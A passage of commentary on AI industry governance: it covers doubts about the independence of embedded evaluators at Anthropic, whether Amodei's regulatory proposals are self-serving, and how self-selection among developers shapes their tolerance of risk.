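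Karpf's objection to the embedded evaluators is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if the evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them, they will eventually apply to join the company, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

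The best reply is that a proposal can benefit a company and still be right. A careful company will gain from a law that makes its rivals careful too. Amodei also supports measures that could cost Anthropic money, such as lawsuits against careless companies and stricter state laws, which a company trying only to protect itself would oppose.

The cynical explanation is also hard to disprove, because a company can be called greedy whether it supports speed or a slowdown. A fairer test is whether the company accepts a binding rule that hurts it more than its rivals. Amodei's proposed speed limit is hard to judge by that test, because it would restrain Anthropic's fastest research but could also make it harder for a competitor to overtake the company.

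However, developers' sincerity does little to prevent excessive risk. People who think the danger is too great tend to leave these companies, as Coxon did, or never join, so those who remain are more likely to believe that going ahead is right. They can sincerely accept a level of risk that most people would reject.
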